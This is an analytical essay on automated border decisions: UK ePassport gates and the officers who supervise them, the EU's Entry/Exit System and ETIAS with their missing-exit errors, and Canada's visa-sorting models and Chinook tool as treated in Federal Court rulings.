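Officers told Neal's inspectors in 2020 and early 2021 that they rarely kept to these times, and that two or three hours at the screen was not uncommon. One officer thought three or four hours was fine, while another found it hard to concentrate after two. Training for the job usually lasted about an hour. Because of the pandemic, the inspectors relied on interviews and couldn't observe the work in any detail.

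In its *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates* (2022), the Home Office accepted the one-hour limit and said that managers had received the instructions again. By May 2023 it considered the matter closed. That month inspectors visited Heathrow's Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted, and this time they could watch the officers at work. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024) reports that officers at all three airports regularly exceeded the limit. Inspectors saw stints of an hour and three-quarters at Stansted, and an officer at Luton had been at the screen for almost two hours.

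The Home Office (2024) again accepted the limit in its reply to this second report, and said local managers would deal with compliance by the end of March 2024, "bearing in mind the need to maintain business delivery". Tuckett's later inspection focused on refusals and didn't check whether the managers had done so.

Even a well-rested officer can supervise only part of what the gate does. She can see when two people enter together, when someone carries a baby into a gate or when a door jams. At Stansted, a monitoring officer noticed at once when a gate's exit doors stuck open. Against guidance, the officer left the monitoring station to stop the passenger, then checked with a colleague that the gate had admitted him. Neal credits this response with preventing a possible breach of the border.

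That was real supervision, because the officer saw the problem in time and could act. But the screen doesn't show whether a tourist intends to work illegally. Although the monitoring officer can stop a visitor from receiving leave, she normally has no independent information to judge whether the visitor should have it. She supervises the physical process and any alerts, but hardly supervises the decision to grant leave.

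Official figures on errors have a similar limitation, because they include only the errors that someone noticed. If a gate wrongly matched an impostor to a stolen passport, it would record an ordinary admission. The Home Office recorded 60 control breaches, in which a gate let someone through by mistake, between 2018 and Neal's first inspection. Most came from gate failures, and others from mistakes by travellers, officers or airport staff. Neal describes breaches as rare, and 60 is a small number for a system that had handled more than 260 million passengers since 2008.

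### The officer in front of the gates

The roving officer is the only one of the three who can easily talk to a traveller before the gate admits her. Border Force created the job in 2015 to protect children and later widened it to cover trafficking, smuggling, immigration offences and terrorism. Any site with more than five gates must have a roving officer, and guidance recommends at least two where more than ten gates are open.

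In May 2023 inspectors saw only one roving officer at each airport, even when Stansted had 30 gates open. Managers at Stansted said the gates sometimes ran with no roving officer. One roving officer at Heathrow spoke to no passengers in 20 minutes and thought spotting unaccompanied children was the monitoring officer's job. Others spent their time directing the queue and answering passengers' questions.

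The inspectors also saw an attentive officer pick out a traveller who was eligible for the gates, look through the passport and find that pages were missing. The officer sent the traveller to a forgery specialist. A gate wouldn't have detected the missing pages because it reads only the photo page and the chip.

Training may help. In a three-week trial at Heathrow's Terminal 2 in 2019, officers with extra training approached 258 passengers, while other officers approached 82. But Home Office analysts had observed the trained team more often and didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant. The trained officers also belonged to a dedicated team, which may explain some of the result.

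The Home Office rejected a recommendation in 2022 to guarantee enough staff for two roving officers, saying that local managers had to decide. In 2024 it accepted that local rosters should provide two when ten or more gates are open.

### The people the gates send to a desk

Border Force's procedures required referrals officers to always assume that a referred traveller might be an impostor. The instruction is understandable because up to 75% of rejections came from the face comparison. But nearly all referred travellers are honest, and staying suspicious through hundreds of them takes effort.

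The officer can use Imposter Detection Equipment, a decision support tool that compares the traveller's face with the passport again. Officers praised it during the first inspection, but in May 2023 inspectors at the three airports didn't see anyone use it.

Neal suggests that this was because so many referrals no longer had anything to do with faces. Suppose a Romanian man applied unsuccessfully for settled status, then succeeded on a second application. He is entitled to use the gates, but the gate may still refer him if the first result remains on Home Office systems. An officer then has to question him and often detains him briefly while checking his status. Luton often needed up to four referrals officers for this reason, and Stansted had six on duty when the inspectors visited.

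These referrals result from mistakes in the records, so better cameras or face software would not prevent them. In October 2025 Border Force issued instructions for removing outdated entries when a traveller arrives. Staff repeatedly told Tuckett's inspectors that old entries were still causing unnecessary stops, which suggested that few officers knew about the process.

One-sided automation also depends on an officer being at the referrals desk, because a traveller whom the gate has correctly rejected could otherwise walk past it. At Heathrow, inspectors saw referrals desks unstaffed for a significant period, although another chapter of the same report says a referrals officer was always in post. At Stansted, officers without radios or desk telephones left their desks to knock on a manager's window, and sometimes failed to close the barrier behind them. The Home Office only partly accepted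 a recommendation to give every officer around the gates a radio, saying it would first review what each site needed.

### What an officer's questions had caught

An officer at a desk can ask visitors what they plan to do and judge whether their answers make sense. Border Force calls this intentions testing, and gates have no equivalent. The 2019 change moved many visitors of seven nationalities from desks to gates within a short time, so it gives some idea of what questioning had achieved.

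Border Force refused 2.8 of every 10,000 travellers from these countries in August 2018 and 1.1 in August 2019, a difference of 170 refusals per million arrivals. August showed the largest change of the year, so it overstates the typical effect. Referrals of these nationalities to counter-terrorism officers fell by 48% in 2019, while referrals of all nationalities fell by 5%.

These figures have more than one possible explanation, so they may not show how many dangerous people the gates let in. The Home Office told Neal that officers might be refusing fewer of these visitors because they were questioning fewer, and that it had warned ministers to expect this. It also pointed out that refusals of all nationalities rose by 6% that year, which could mean that officers were using the time they had saved to examine riskier travellers.

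A regional director added that Americans had previously received the most refusals, mostly in subjective cases. If so, the drop in refusals may partly reflect fewer people being wrongly refused. Frontline officers disagreed, believing that they were now missing visitors who weren't genuine and some who were mentally unwell.

The Home Office could not choose between these accounts because it lacked information about what happened to the visitors after the gates admitted them. Its enforcement staff, for instance, did not track crimes committed by visitors of the seven nationalities. Neal recommended that it investigate the causes. The Home Office accepted the recommendation in 2022, but described the remaining effects as expected and said it would monitor them as part of its normal work.

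The counter-terrorism figures need particular care because a referral records an officer's concern, not whether it was justified. Even so, the security and policing agencies had acknowledged before the change that it would make previously unknown threats harder to detect, but were content for it to go ahead. Gates can check travellers against a watchlist, but this only helps detect people who are already on it.

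### Trafficked and vulnerable people

Charities and the Home Office disagree about whether gates make it harder to find trafficked people. One charity told Neal that gates almost completely remove protection for vulnerable travellers, because nobody speaks to them. In 2018 the Home Office had argued that gates would give officers more time to look for victims.

Some of Border Force's practice supports the charities. Officers at Glasgow closed the gates for flights from Bucharest so that an officer would meet every passenger. Between 2018 and the end of 2020, officers at Glasgow identified 137 potential victims of modern slavery among British and EU nationals, compared with 60 across all of Heathrow's terminals. But the Glasgow officers chose those flights because they already considered them high-risk, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their success came from closing the gates.

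The Home Office's best argument is that many victims can't be recognised at the border by anyone. A woman who believes she is travelling to a hotel job has not yet been exploited, and may answer an officer's questions honestly and cheerfully. One of the outside experts Neal consulted also said such cases were very hard to identify at a desk.

In its 2022 reply, the Home Office added that it had seen no evidence that the gates had reduced its ability to find potential victims. But its records were unlikely to contain such evidence, because they didn't show whether officers had found a victim at the gates or at a desk, and there was no central record of other kinds of vulnerability. After the seven nationalities gained access, the number of potential victims identified among them fell from 11 to 3 in a year. That could mean that officers missed some victims because of the gates, but the numbers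 are very small, and the second year included the start of the pandemic.

The Home Office agreed to record safeguarding stops properly and first expected to have a system for this in 2022. By May 2023, it hoped to have one in October 2023. Without such records, it is difficult to test the department's claim that officers around the gates will protect the younger children who can now use them.

### Refusals in 2025 and the plans for fewer questions

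In 2025, Border Force refused entry to 18,279 people who then left, according to official statistics that Tuckett cites. That was about 0.03% of the 59 million non-British arrivals. Where officers recorded a reason, the most common one, at 53%, was that they weren't satisfied that the person was a genuine visitor, which is a judgment that the gates don't make.

Romanians and Bulgarians made up more than a third of those refused, although both can use the gates. A nationality's eligibility is therefore a weak predictor of whether an officer would have doubts about a particular traveller. The totals are only a rough guide, since they include stowaways and people who chose to go home before an officer decided. The underlying records are also poor. In one, the date of the first encounter was 21 May 6202, and about 1 in 13 lacked a reason for refusal.

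Tuckett found no evidence that officers were refusing people inappropriately, and none of the 100 decisions he examined was obviously wrong. In 25 of them, however, inspectors couldn't find a clearly argued decision in the case notes. Staff also said that, because queues were growing, managers pressured them to admit people they wanted to examine further. Comparisons between the gates and staffed desks therefore shouldn't assume that officers always question passengers carefully.

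The larger issue in Tuckett's report is how much questioning will remain. The government wants to do more checks before people travel and automate more arrivals. Visitors who don't need a visa may now need an electronic travel authorisation, but the Home Office expected this to help little in detecting known threats. It also thought unknown threats might become harder to identify at the border.

Tuckett regards questioning as one of the few ways left to find risks that don't appear in advance data. He reported that the Home Office had not considered the effect of doing less of it. The Home Office replied in spring 2026 that it was considering the effect but could not yet measure it, because the new systems, including contactless travel, were still being designed. Tuckett's first recommendation was that Border Force work out which human interactions the physical border still needs.

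### When the gates fail, and gates without contact

On the evening of 7 May 2024, a technical fault disabled passport gates at airports across the country for several hours, and travellers who would have used them had to queue for officers. A gate that can't complete its checks stays shut, so this kind of failure causes delays but doesn't let people through unchecked. The stuck doors at Stansted were a more dangerous kind of fault, though on a much smaller scale.

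Keeping the gates shut works only if there are enough officers to replace them. Tuckett found comprehensive plans for system failures and significant investment in those plans. He also noted that the workforce was shrinking as automation grew, which will make a long national failure harder to manage with officers alone.

The Home Office began introducing contactless gates on 6 October 2026, about six months after it told Tuckett that contactless travel was still in the design phase. A gate that doesn't read a passport may verify the traveller's face against one expected record or identify the traveller by searching many records. The difference is technically important, but the word "contactless" covers both designs.

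## Europe's Entry/Exit System and travel authorisation

The European Union assesses visitors over months using two linked systems, whereas a British gate does so in seconds. The Entry/Exit System (EES) records when each non-EU visitor arrives and leaves, and calculates whether they have stayed too long. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will determine before the trip whether a visitor who needs no visa may travel. ETIAS will check applications against EES records, so a mistake at one airport can affect an application made two years later.

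Of the two systems, only the Entry/Exit System (EES) is running. It started on 12 October 2025, according to *EU Entry/Exit System*, the British government's guidance for travellers (2026). It replaces passport stamps in the Schengen area, the 29 European countries that have mostly ended passport checks at the borders between them. The European Commission declared it fully operational on 10 April 2026. By then border authorities had registered more than 52 million entries and exits, according to *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System*, published by PubAffairs Bruxelles.

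The EU had planned to open ETIAS in the last quarter of 2026, but in August it removed that date from the official website, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*. In October, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told national governments to expect a start in 2027, Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!* reports. In mid-November the official website still gave no date and accepted no applications, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*. For now, the only guide to how ETIAS will treat applicants is the law that created it, Regulation 2018/1240.

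### What the kiosk may do alone

Visitors create a digital file on their first trip under the EES. According to Afar's *Traveling to Europe This Summer?*, they usually scan their passports at a self-service kiosk and give a facial image and fingerprints. The file lasts three years, and border authorities in all 29 EES countries use it to verify visitors' identities. IATA, the airlines' trade association, says a passport check used to take 20 to 25 seconds and now takes 90 seconds when everything works.

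Under the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's common rulebook for its external borders, a traveller may use a kiosk only if her passport has a chip with a readable photograph. The kiosk confirms that the chip is genuine, compares the photograph with her live face, looks for an existing file and collects any missing information. The kiosk is a decision support system because the Code doesn't allow it to admit her. A border guard must then check that her passport and face match those the kiosk captured, and that she meets the conditions of entry, such as having a believable purpose and enough money.

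If the country allows it, a traveller who already has a file can complete the whole check at a machine and leave through a gate. The Code still requires a guard, who receives the machine's results and either authorises the crossing or refers the traveller to a colleague. Even if the traveller passes every test, the guard can refer them for reasons other than the results.

The Schengen Borders Code requires a guard to authorise entry through an automated gate. British law has no such requirement, and a visitor gets leave to enter simply by passing through the gate. On paper, then, the EU has a human in the loop for admission and the United Kingdom doesn't. In practice, the difference depends on what a guard has to do to "authorise" someone. If the gates open unless the guard intervenes, the guard is only on the loop, and the Code's wording doesn't clearly rule that out.

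The rules on refusing entry are less ambiguous. A border guard must give the reasons for a refusal on a standard form, and the traveller may appeal. But an appeal doesn't suspend the refusal, so the traveller has to go home before the appeal is decided.

### Counting the days

Most short-stay visitors may spend at most 90 days in the Schengen area in any period of 180 days. Days of arrival and departure both count. Write P(d) = 1 if the visitor was in the area at any time on day d, and P(d) = 0 otherwise. Her stay on day d is within the limit if

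P(d − 179) + P(d − 178) + … + P(d) ≤ 90

The 180-day window ends on the day in question and moves forward every day, so old trips gradually drop out of it.

Suppose a British woman visits Spain from 1 to 20 March 2026 and Portugal from 10 May to 8 June, and then flies to France on 1 September. The window on that day reaches back to 6 March. It includes 15 of her 20 days in Spain and all 30 in Portugal, so her arrival day counts as her 46th. She can stay for 60 days, until 30 October, because her remaining days in Spain drop out of the window while she is in France.

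EES includes a calculator for working out a visitor's permitted stay, which few people can do correctly in their heads. It shows a border guard how long an arriving visitor may stay and whether a departing one has overstayed. Visitors can look up their own remaining days on an official website.

EES also searches its records for people whose permitted stay has run out with no recorded exit, and puts them on a list of overstayers that national authorities can consult. No officer decides to add a particular person, so this listing is autonomous under the definitions used for the gates. A human must still decide on any fine, refusal or entry ban that follows.

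### The missing exit

Now suppose that the Portuguese airport fails to record the woman's departure on 8 June. Everything else about her travel stays the same.

| Date | Where she is | Days in the window if Portugal recorded the exit | Days in the window if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Flying home | 50 | 50 |
| 18 July | At home | 50 | 90 |
| 1 September | Landing in France | 46 | 130 |

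From 19 July she appears to have overstayed, although she has been in England for six weeks. The calculator's arithmetic is correct in both columns, but it has counted every day since 10 May as a day in the Schengen area because no record shows that she left.

Exits go unrecorded partly because EU law let countries suspend EES checks at busy times to shorten queues. Travelling for Business' *EES 90-day limit errors leave business travellers proving EU exits* reports that officers then went back to checking passports by hand and let some departing passengers through with neither a stamp nor an electronic record. Nothing alerted these travellers to the missing record, so they learned of it at their next border. The power to suspend checks was due to end on 6 September 2026, and nine governments, including those of France, Germany and Italy, asked to keep it, according to Biometric Update's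 *EES faces fresh political pressure despite security gains*.

Antena 3's *Sistemul EES provoacă în continuare haos în aeroporturi*, citing The Times, reports that the EU never tested EES from end to end before launching it, and that some crossing points collected fingerprints and photographs that officials knew they couldn't send to the central system. A Commission spokesman said EES was working well at nearly every crossing point.

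Both accounts could be true. If half of the first 52 million records were exits, and border authorities had missed one more exit for every thousand they recorded, about 26,000 departures would be missing. That rate is hypothetical, but it shows how a system can work well almost everywhere and still wrongly list many people.

#### Who has to prove what

Under the Schengen Borders Code, authorities may presume that a visitor has overstayed if EES shows no exit after her permitted stay ended. An officer still decides, but the visitor has the burden of proof. She can rebut the presumption with any credible evidence, such as tickets or proof that she was somewhere else, and the authorities must then correct the record. EES has largely replaced exit stamps, so she has less evidence that she left on time.

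EES keeps a completed entry and exit record for three years after the exit. If it has no record of an exit, it keeps the data for five years after the permitted stay ended, so an error that leaves an exit unrecorded can last longer than an ordinary record.

*Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban*, Pasola's November 2026 report for the consumer organisation Which?, describes a case much like the invented one. In October a guard at Marseille airport stopped Moyes, a British novelist, on her way home from five days in France. She had spent 23 days in the Schengen area in six months, but EES had no record of her exit after a trip to Portugal in May. A senior officer warned her that she risked a €10,000 fine and a two-year ban if she came back before sorting it out.

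Moyes could hardly have arrived in France in October without leaving Portugal first, so the trip itself was evidence that the record was incomplete. But it didn't prove when she left, which the day count depends on. *Europe's New Entry/Exit System Could Ban and Fine You* (Frommer's) adds that she hired an immigration lawyer, and that the Portuguese authorities wanted a lawyer-certified copy of her passport and proof of departure, such as boarding cards.

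Paula Pugh, from Norfolk, flew to Reggio Calabria in southern Italy for her husband's 60th birthday. According to British press accounts summarised in StrettoWeb's *Reggio Calabria, arriva con Ryanair per una vacanza ma viene rimpatriata* (2026), EES wrongly showed her as an overstayer, and police put her on a flight home and gave her passport to the captain. The Italian authorities had not yet given their version. The Commission has cited nearly 44,000 refusals of entry as evidence that EES works, but if these accounts are right, a total like that would also include mistaken refusals like hers.

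Other errors have different causes. An officer at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport told a Which? reader that the gates rejected him because he had several EES files and the software couldn't determine which one to query. Police in Romania stopped a British woman over a trip her identical twin had taken, and accused her of lending out her passport. Biometric Update's *Getlink says unstable EU software could delay biometric border checks* reports that experts blamed a faulty exit record in Amsterdam and officers who relied on face recognition alone, skipping the required fingerprint and passport checks. The Romanian border police admitted that staff hadn't followed procedure.

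These reports come from people who complained, mostly Britons who told the British press, so they don't measure how often EES is wrong. But they show that the problem lasted well beyond the summer, since Rowland (2026), in *We've been wrongly flagged in France as 90-day EES overstayers*, was still collecting cases in December.

Britain's Foreign Office and the European Commission give travellers different advice on correcting a record. The Foreign Office tells them to raise the matter with border officials on their next trip and to bring evidence. The Commission says they can complain to the data protection authority of the country concerned, and offers the online calculator so that they can spot the error at home. Asking at the border is simple but risky, because the officer can refuse them entry as well as correct the record.

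HeadTopics' *EU Entry/Exit System Fails to Record Rome Exit, Causing 2.5-Hour Brussels Queue* describes an Australian whose June exit from Rome was missing from the system. He learned that a correction from the Italian police might take 30 days, but he was flying in a week. He took boarding passes and American border records to Brussels, where an officer corrected the record at the desk.

### How ETIAS will process an application

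According to the Government of the Netherlands, citizens of 59 countries will need ETIAS. An authorisation will cost €20, cover 30 European countries and last up to three years, or until the passport expires. It won't guarantee entry, since a border guard will still check the traveller on arrival. Applying will be voluntary for at least the first six months, according to UNIAN's *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS* (2026), and a grace period for first-time travellers will follow.

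The applicant fills in an online form with her name, date and place of birth, nationality, passport details and home address. She also gives her level of education, her occupation and the first country she plans to visit. Further questions cover convictions for serious crimes, stays in war zones and orders to leave a country.

ETIAS software will then compare the applicant's answers with databases that hold records of stolen passports, entry bans, arrest warrants, and past refusals of visas and travel authorisations, as well as data from the police organisations Europol and Interpol. It will check whether EES has ever listed the applicant as an overstayer. It will also search a watchlist of people whom Europol or a national government suspects of terrorism or other serious crime, or has reasonable grounds to think will commit it.

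The screening rules in Article 33, by contrast, are used to find applicants of a certain type. The Commission first defines the risks, using statistics such as an unusually high rate of overstaying in some group of travellers, or a correlation between answers on the form and later refusals at the border. A Central Unit at Frontex then writes risk indicators, each combining features from a fixed list: age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, education and occupation. An indicator might cover men of one nationality aged 20 to 30 who live in a certain city and work in construction. The regulation forbids indicators based only on sex or age, and any that use information revealing, among other things, race, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or disability.

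A match of any sort is a "hit", and what happens next depends on whether there is one.

| Result of the software's comparison | Who acts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No hit | Nobody | ETIAS issues the authorisation automatically (Article 21) |
| A hit that turns out to be a mistake | The Central Unit, which deletes it | ETIAS issues the authorisation if no other hit remains |
| A confirmed entry ban or stolen passport in the EU's own alert database | A national unit | The unit must refuse |
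| Any other confirmed hit | A national unit | The unit assesses the risk and decides |

The Central Unit has 12 hours to check a hit. The national unit normally has to decide within four days of the application, but it has up to 14 days if it asks for documents and up to 30 if it wants an interview. A unit that has doubts but not enough reason to refuse can issue the authorisation and attach a flag to recommend that border guards examine the traveller more closely.

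In the row where the unit must refuse, a human takes the decision but has no discretion once she has confirmed the match. For risk indicators, by contrast, the law never allows a national unit to decide automatically because an applicant fits a profile. The unit has to assess that applicant individually.

Because travel authorisation applications are checked against EES, the woman whose departure from Portugal went unrecorded would get a hit when she applied, and would again have to rebut the presumption that she had overstayed, this time before a different official. Missing exits could also distort the screening rules. If busy holiday airports often fail to record British departures, British travellers will appear to overstay more than they do, and an indicator based on those figures would send more British applicants to manual review. The Central Unit would have to correct the statistics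 for missing exits before using them.

### Can a machine that only approves do harm?

By law, ETIAS can approve applications automatically but can't refuse them. The usual defence of such one-sided automation is that it can't harm any applicant, because anyone it doesn't approve gets the human decision they would have had anyway.

Norway's automatic approval of some family residence and citizenship applications, which Palmiotto described, is the best example in support of this defence. Suppose a caseworker has 100 files and needs an hour for each. Without the software, the average applicant waits about 50 working hours. If the software grants 60 of the applications immediately, the other 40 applicants wait about 20 working hours on average, so they benefit too.

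But that result depends on what the authority does with the time it saves. If it also cuts the caseworker's hours by 60%, the last 40 applicants are back to waiting about 50 hours. They are also now the only people in the queue, so it is easier for everyone else to ignore.

ETIAS is harder to defend by comparing it with what a traveller would have faced without it. A Canadian tourist currently needs no authorisation to visit Paris and meets a guard only on arrival. Once ETIAS becomes compulsory, an applicant who gets a hit will face an official, a delay and a possible refusal before she travels. Supporters can reply that governments worried about visa-free travel might otherwise bring back visas for everyone. That may be right, but the defence then rests on a political forecast rather than on the claim that the machine itself is harmless.

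#### Who gets the scrutiny

Even if every final decision were correct, the software would still determine which applicants get an answer in minutes and which wait for weeks. If 1,000 of a million applicants would overstay, and the screening rules flagged 40% of them and 5% of everyone else, the rules would flag 400 future overstayers and 49,950 other applicants.

| | Applicants | Flagged | Approved automatically |
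|---|---|---|---|
| Would overstay | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Would leave on time | 999,000 | 49,950 | 949,050 |

With these invented figures, officials would examine about 125 honest applicants for every future overstayer. The honest applicants would share nationalities, cities and jobs rather than being a random sample, and the same people could get a hit each time they renewed their authorisation.

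The best defence of written risk indicators is that border officers profile too. Nobody can inspect an officer's hunches about young men from certain places, but a written indicator can be read, tested and withdrawn. The regulation also requires the Central Unit to evaluate its indicators and consult other bodies about them. The advantage over officers' hunches is much smaller if nobody measures how often each indicator flags honest people, or if city and occupation together act as a proxy for ethnic origin, which the law excludes.

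Profiles can also be self-reinforcing, because officials who examine one group more closely will find more reasons to refuse its members, and the Commission uses refusal rates, among other statistics, to define the risks. The Central Unit could test for this by having officials examine a small random sample of applicants who got no hit. If problems were as common among them as among applicants who got a hit, the indicator would be useless.

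#### Wrong approvals

Even if an approval harms no applicant, it can harm other people. In the example, 600 future overstayers receive authorisation automatically, and a more dangerous person could too if no database or watchlist held anything against him. His potential victims are not applicants and cannot appeal the approval.

Defenders point out that an authorisation only allows someone to travel to the border, where a guard can still refuse entry, and that authorities can revoke it later. Each automated step looks safe as long as a person can check the traveller afterwards, so the strength of this defence depends on how much checking is left at the border. In the United Kingdom, a visitor can already travel on an electronic authorisation and enter through an automated gate, so there may be no officer who asks any questions at either stage. The EU's rule that a guard must authorise the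 crossing is meant to prevent this, which is another reason why it matters what a guard has to do to authorise one.

#### Starting from a hit

A referral can also change how an official treats an applicant, which the defence assumes it does not. She opens the file because the system found a match. If she approves a flagged traveller who later commits a crime, her decision is on record with the warning attached, whereas she will probably never hear about a wrongful refusal. Her incentives therefore favour refusal even when the match is weak, and automation bias also makes refusal more likely.

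ETIAS has no cases yet, but EES puts officers in much the same position. The officer in Marseille treated Moyes as an overstayer because of a blank field, and the officers in Romania trusted a face match over the passport. The officer in Brussels looked at the evidence and corrected the file. Officers can therefore overrule the system, but whether they do seems to depend on the officer and on what evidence the traveller happens to be carrying.

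The regulation requires officials to assess each case individually and gives applicants a right of appeal. A refused applicant must be told the ground for refusal and can appeal in the country that refused her, under that country's law. These safeguards may well make officials more careful, but an appeal is an unattractive remedy for a tourist, who would have to pursue a foreign authority over a holiday that will probably be over before the case is heard. She also can't learn from a stated ground such as "illegal immigration risk" which combination of age, city and job drew attention to her.

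The right of appeal in ETIAS also covers only part of the harm. Under the regulation, a woman who waits 30 days, attends an interview and misses a wedding before getting her authorisation has no refusal to appeal against. She can ask for a correction if the hit came from wrong data, but if it came from a profile, her data may all be correct. Lawyers can argue over whether data protection law covers favourable decisions at all. Canada sorts visitor visa applications in a similar way to ETIAS.

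## Canada's sorting of visitor visa applications

Canada's system for sorting visa applications is similar in design to ETIAS, but it has been running since 2018, so there is much more evidence about it. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, now uses it for all visitor visa applications from abroad. The software can approve one part of an application but can't refuse anyone.

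Officers also use Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool that displays applications and helps them write the reasons for their decisions. People often confuse it with the sorting system. Most of the court cases are about Chinook, while the published impact assessment covers the sorting system.

### How the models sort applications

IRCC first used models to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister. In January 2022 it updated the models for those two countries and added a third for the rest of the world. All three models sort applications and automatically approve the eligibility of the straightforward ones.

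An applicant is eligible if they meet the conditions for the visa, such as being likely to leave Canada on time. An officer decides admissibility separately by checking for security and criminal concerns. The officer can overturn the software's finding on eligibility and always makes the final decision. For some electronic travel authorisations, by contrast, IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* shows that software handles the whole approval.

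| Step | Visitor visa, routine file | Visitor visa, any other file | Electronic travel authorisation, some files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Software approves; an officer may overturn this | An officer decides | Software approves |
| Admissibility | An officer decides | An officer decides | Software approves |
| Final approval | An officer | An officer | Software |
| Refusal | An officer | An officer | An officer |

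An officer is therefore in the loop for every visitor visa, but the sorting and the automatic approval of eligibility are autonomous steps.

Officers write some of the sorting rules, and IRCC derives others by machine learning, as its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains. Software scans past applications to estimate how likely an officer is to approve a similar one. Staff review the resulting rules before IRCC uses them, and the system can't add new rules by itself. IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, but IRCC (2022) gave one example of a routine applicant, someone Canada had approved for a visit in the past ten years.

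*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined IRCC's impact assessment of the system and a technical review by Canada's National Research Council. The models are decision trees, which divide past applications by one feature after another, such as whether the applicant has visited Canada before and then the planned length of stay, until they form small groups of similar files. If officers approved almost everyone in a group, IRCC can write a rule that approves the eligibility of any new applicant with the same features.

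Refusals were a fairly small share of the past files, which makes such a model harder to build. Suppose officers had refused 10,000 of 100,000 applicants. A model that predicted approval for everyone would be right 90% of the time but useless for finding difficult cases. Developers can address this by under-sampling, which means discarding many of the approvals before building the tree. If they kept one approval in nine, they would have 10,000 of each outcome. A group with 950 approvals and 50 refusals in this reduced data would appear to have a 5% refusal rate, but the true rate would be about 0.6%, because the 950 approvals represent 8,550 in the full data.

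The reviewers praised the decision trees as transparent but recommended trying more complex models, such as neural networks. IRCC kept the trees because they were easier to explain. The reviewers also endorsed IRCC's plan to retrain the models every three months.

By January 2022, the system had helped sort more than a million applications, and IRCC reported that officers could assess routine files 87% faster. This could mean that the time fell by 87%, which would cut a ten-minute assessment to 1.3 minutes, or that the speed rose by 87%, which would cut it to a little over five. The figure applies only to routine files and doesn't measure how long applicants wait.

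### What an officer knows about the sorting

Das and colleagues report that, according to the impact assessment, officers don't know the sorting rules and receive no information about the system's analysis. IRCC wants officers to judge each application independently.

However, an officer probably can't avoid learning the result. If she receives a file only for an admissibility check, she knows the software has approved eligibility, and if she has to assess eligibility herself, she can infer that it hasn't. IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse, and this training would have little purpose if they couldn't tell which applications lacked one.

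IRCC openly shows officers the results of another system, which sorts work permit applications from people already in Canada. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) for that system, officers receive a spreadsheet with the result for each application. The user manual states that the categories are administrative and do not indicate an applicant's risk. Warnings like this may help, but they rely on officers to disregard information that IRCC has given them.

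Besides speeding up approvals, IRCC's software looks for possible fraud. The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, introduced in 2023, uses machine learning to find patterns in cases where officers have confirmed that applicants misused the system, for example with forged documents. IRCC then uses these patterns to select new applications for further verification. IRCC says that the tool's output doesn't go directly to the officer who decides the application, and that a two-step process with human involvement reduces the risk of a refusal based only on a flag. The selected applicants still face extra checks, which Palmiotto would call automated suspicion.

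### Chinook

Officers keep visa files in IRCC's main case system, where they have to switch between several screens. Chinook, which runs in Microsoft Excel, puts the information from many applications in one window. Officers can prepare decisions there, with reasons for any refusal, and Chinook transfers both to the main system. IRCC's *Processing aids* reports that Chinook increases the number of applications an office processes by up to 35%.

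IRCC says that Chinook doesn't use artificial intelligence and neither makes nor recommends decisions. But officers can use it to create "risk indicators" and flag particular words to help identify applications of concern or priority, according to Meurrens on Immigration, a Canadian immigration law blog that draws on an affidavit filed in the Federal Court. Chinook can also generate refusal notes. Officers see an on-screen warning that the display doesn't replace reading the documents, and an instruction to write their own note if the generated one doesn't match their reasons.

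Chinook can also display notes that other automated tools have produced from the case file. Officers may therefore see machine learning results in Chinook, although the spreadsheet itself uses no machine learning.

### What the Federal Court has decided

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, applied for a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators in Canada. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused the application. Haghshenas argued that the decision was unfair because artificial intelligence, namely the Chinook software, had helped produce it.

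Justice Henry Brown rejected this argument in the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). The evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision. Brown accepted, contrary to IRCC's description of Chinook, that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but he didn't think its use mattered. He held that a court should ask whether the decision was reasonable on the record, and that focusing on the software would "elevate process over substance".

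Haghshenas had a poor case for testing whether an officer had really exercised judgment, because someone had evidently studied the business plan. The officer's notes discussed an engineer's proposed salary, the lack of suitable warehouse space and a forecast first-year profit of more than $540,000 with no evidence of clients. The argument that an officer did not exercise judgment is stronger when the notes could apply to almost any applicant.

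*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes how the court handled later cases. In *Raja* (2023), the court rejected a similar challenge because the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer overlook anything important. In *Safarian* (2023), a study permit case, the officer's notes were mostly standard wording that Chinook appeared to have generated. Justice Grammond held that standard wording is acceptable if the court can still see that the officer considered the facts, but he found the reasons illogical and set the refusal aside.

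In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer hadn't properly considered an applicant's detailed study plan. Justice Grammond didn't find that Chinook had caused the error, but he warned that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application. *Mehrara* (2024) concerned a study permit and an accompanying visitor visa. Justice Battista set the decision aside because the officer's reasons didn't respond to the evidence. He didn't find that Chinook had restricted the officer's discretion or made the process unfair.

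The court therefore protects applicants against bad reasons, whatever produced them. This approach is sensible if the reasons show how the officer reached the decision. It works less well if an officer decides based on a risk indicator and then adds a plausible explanation, because the record may not show that the indicator was used.

An applicant who suspects this will struggle to prove it. In *Ocran* (2022), the government had to explain why the official record didn't include the Chinook spreadsheets, which IRCC hadn't kept. According to the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*, the court dismissed the case on other grounds and left that question open. In *Mehrara*, Battista thought the court could review the case without the deleted material, but cautioned that routinely deleting it may not be best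 practice, especially where there were risk indicators.

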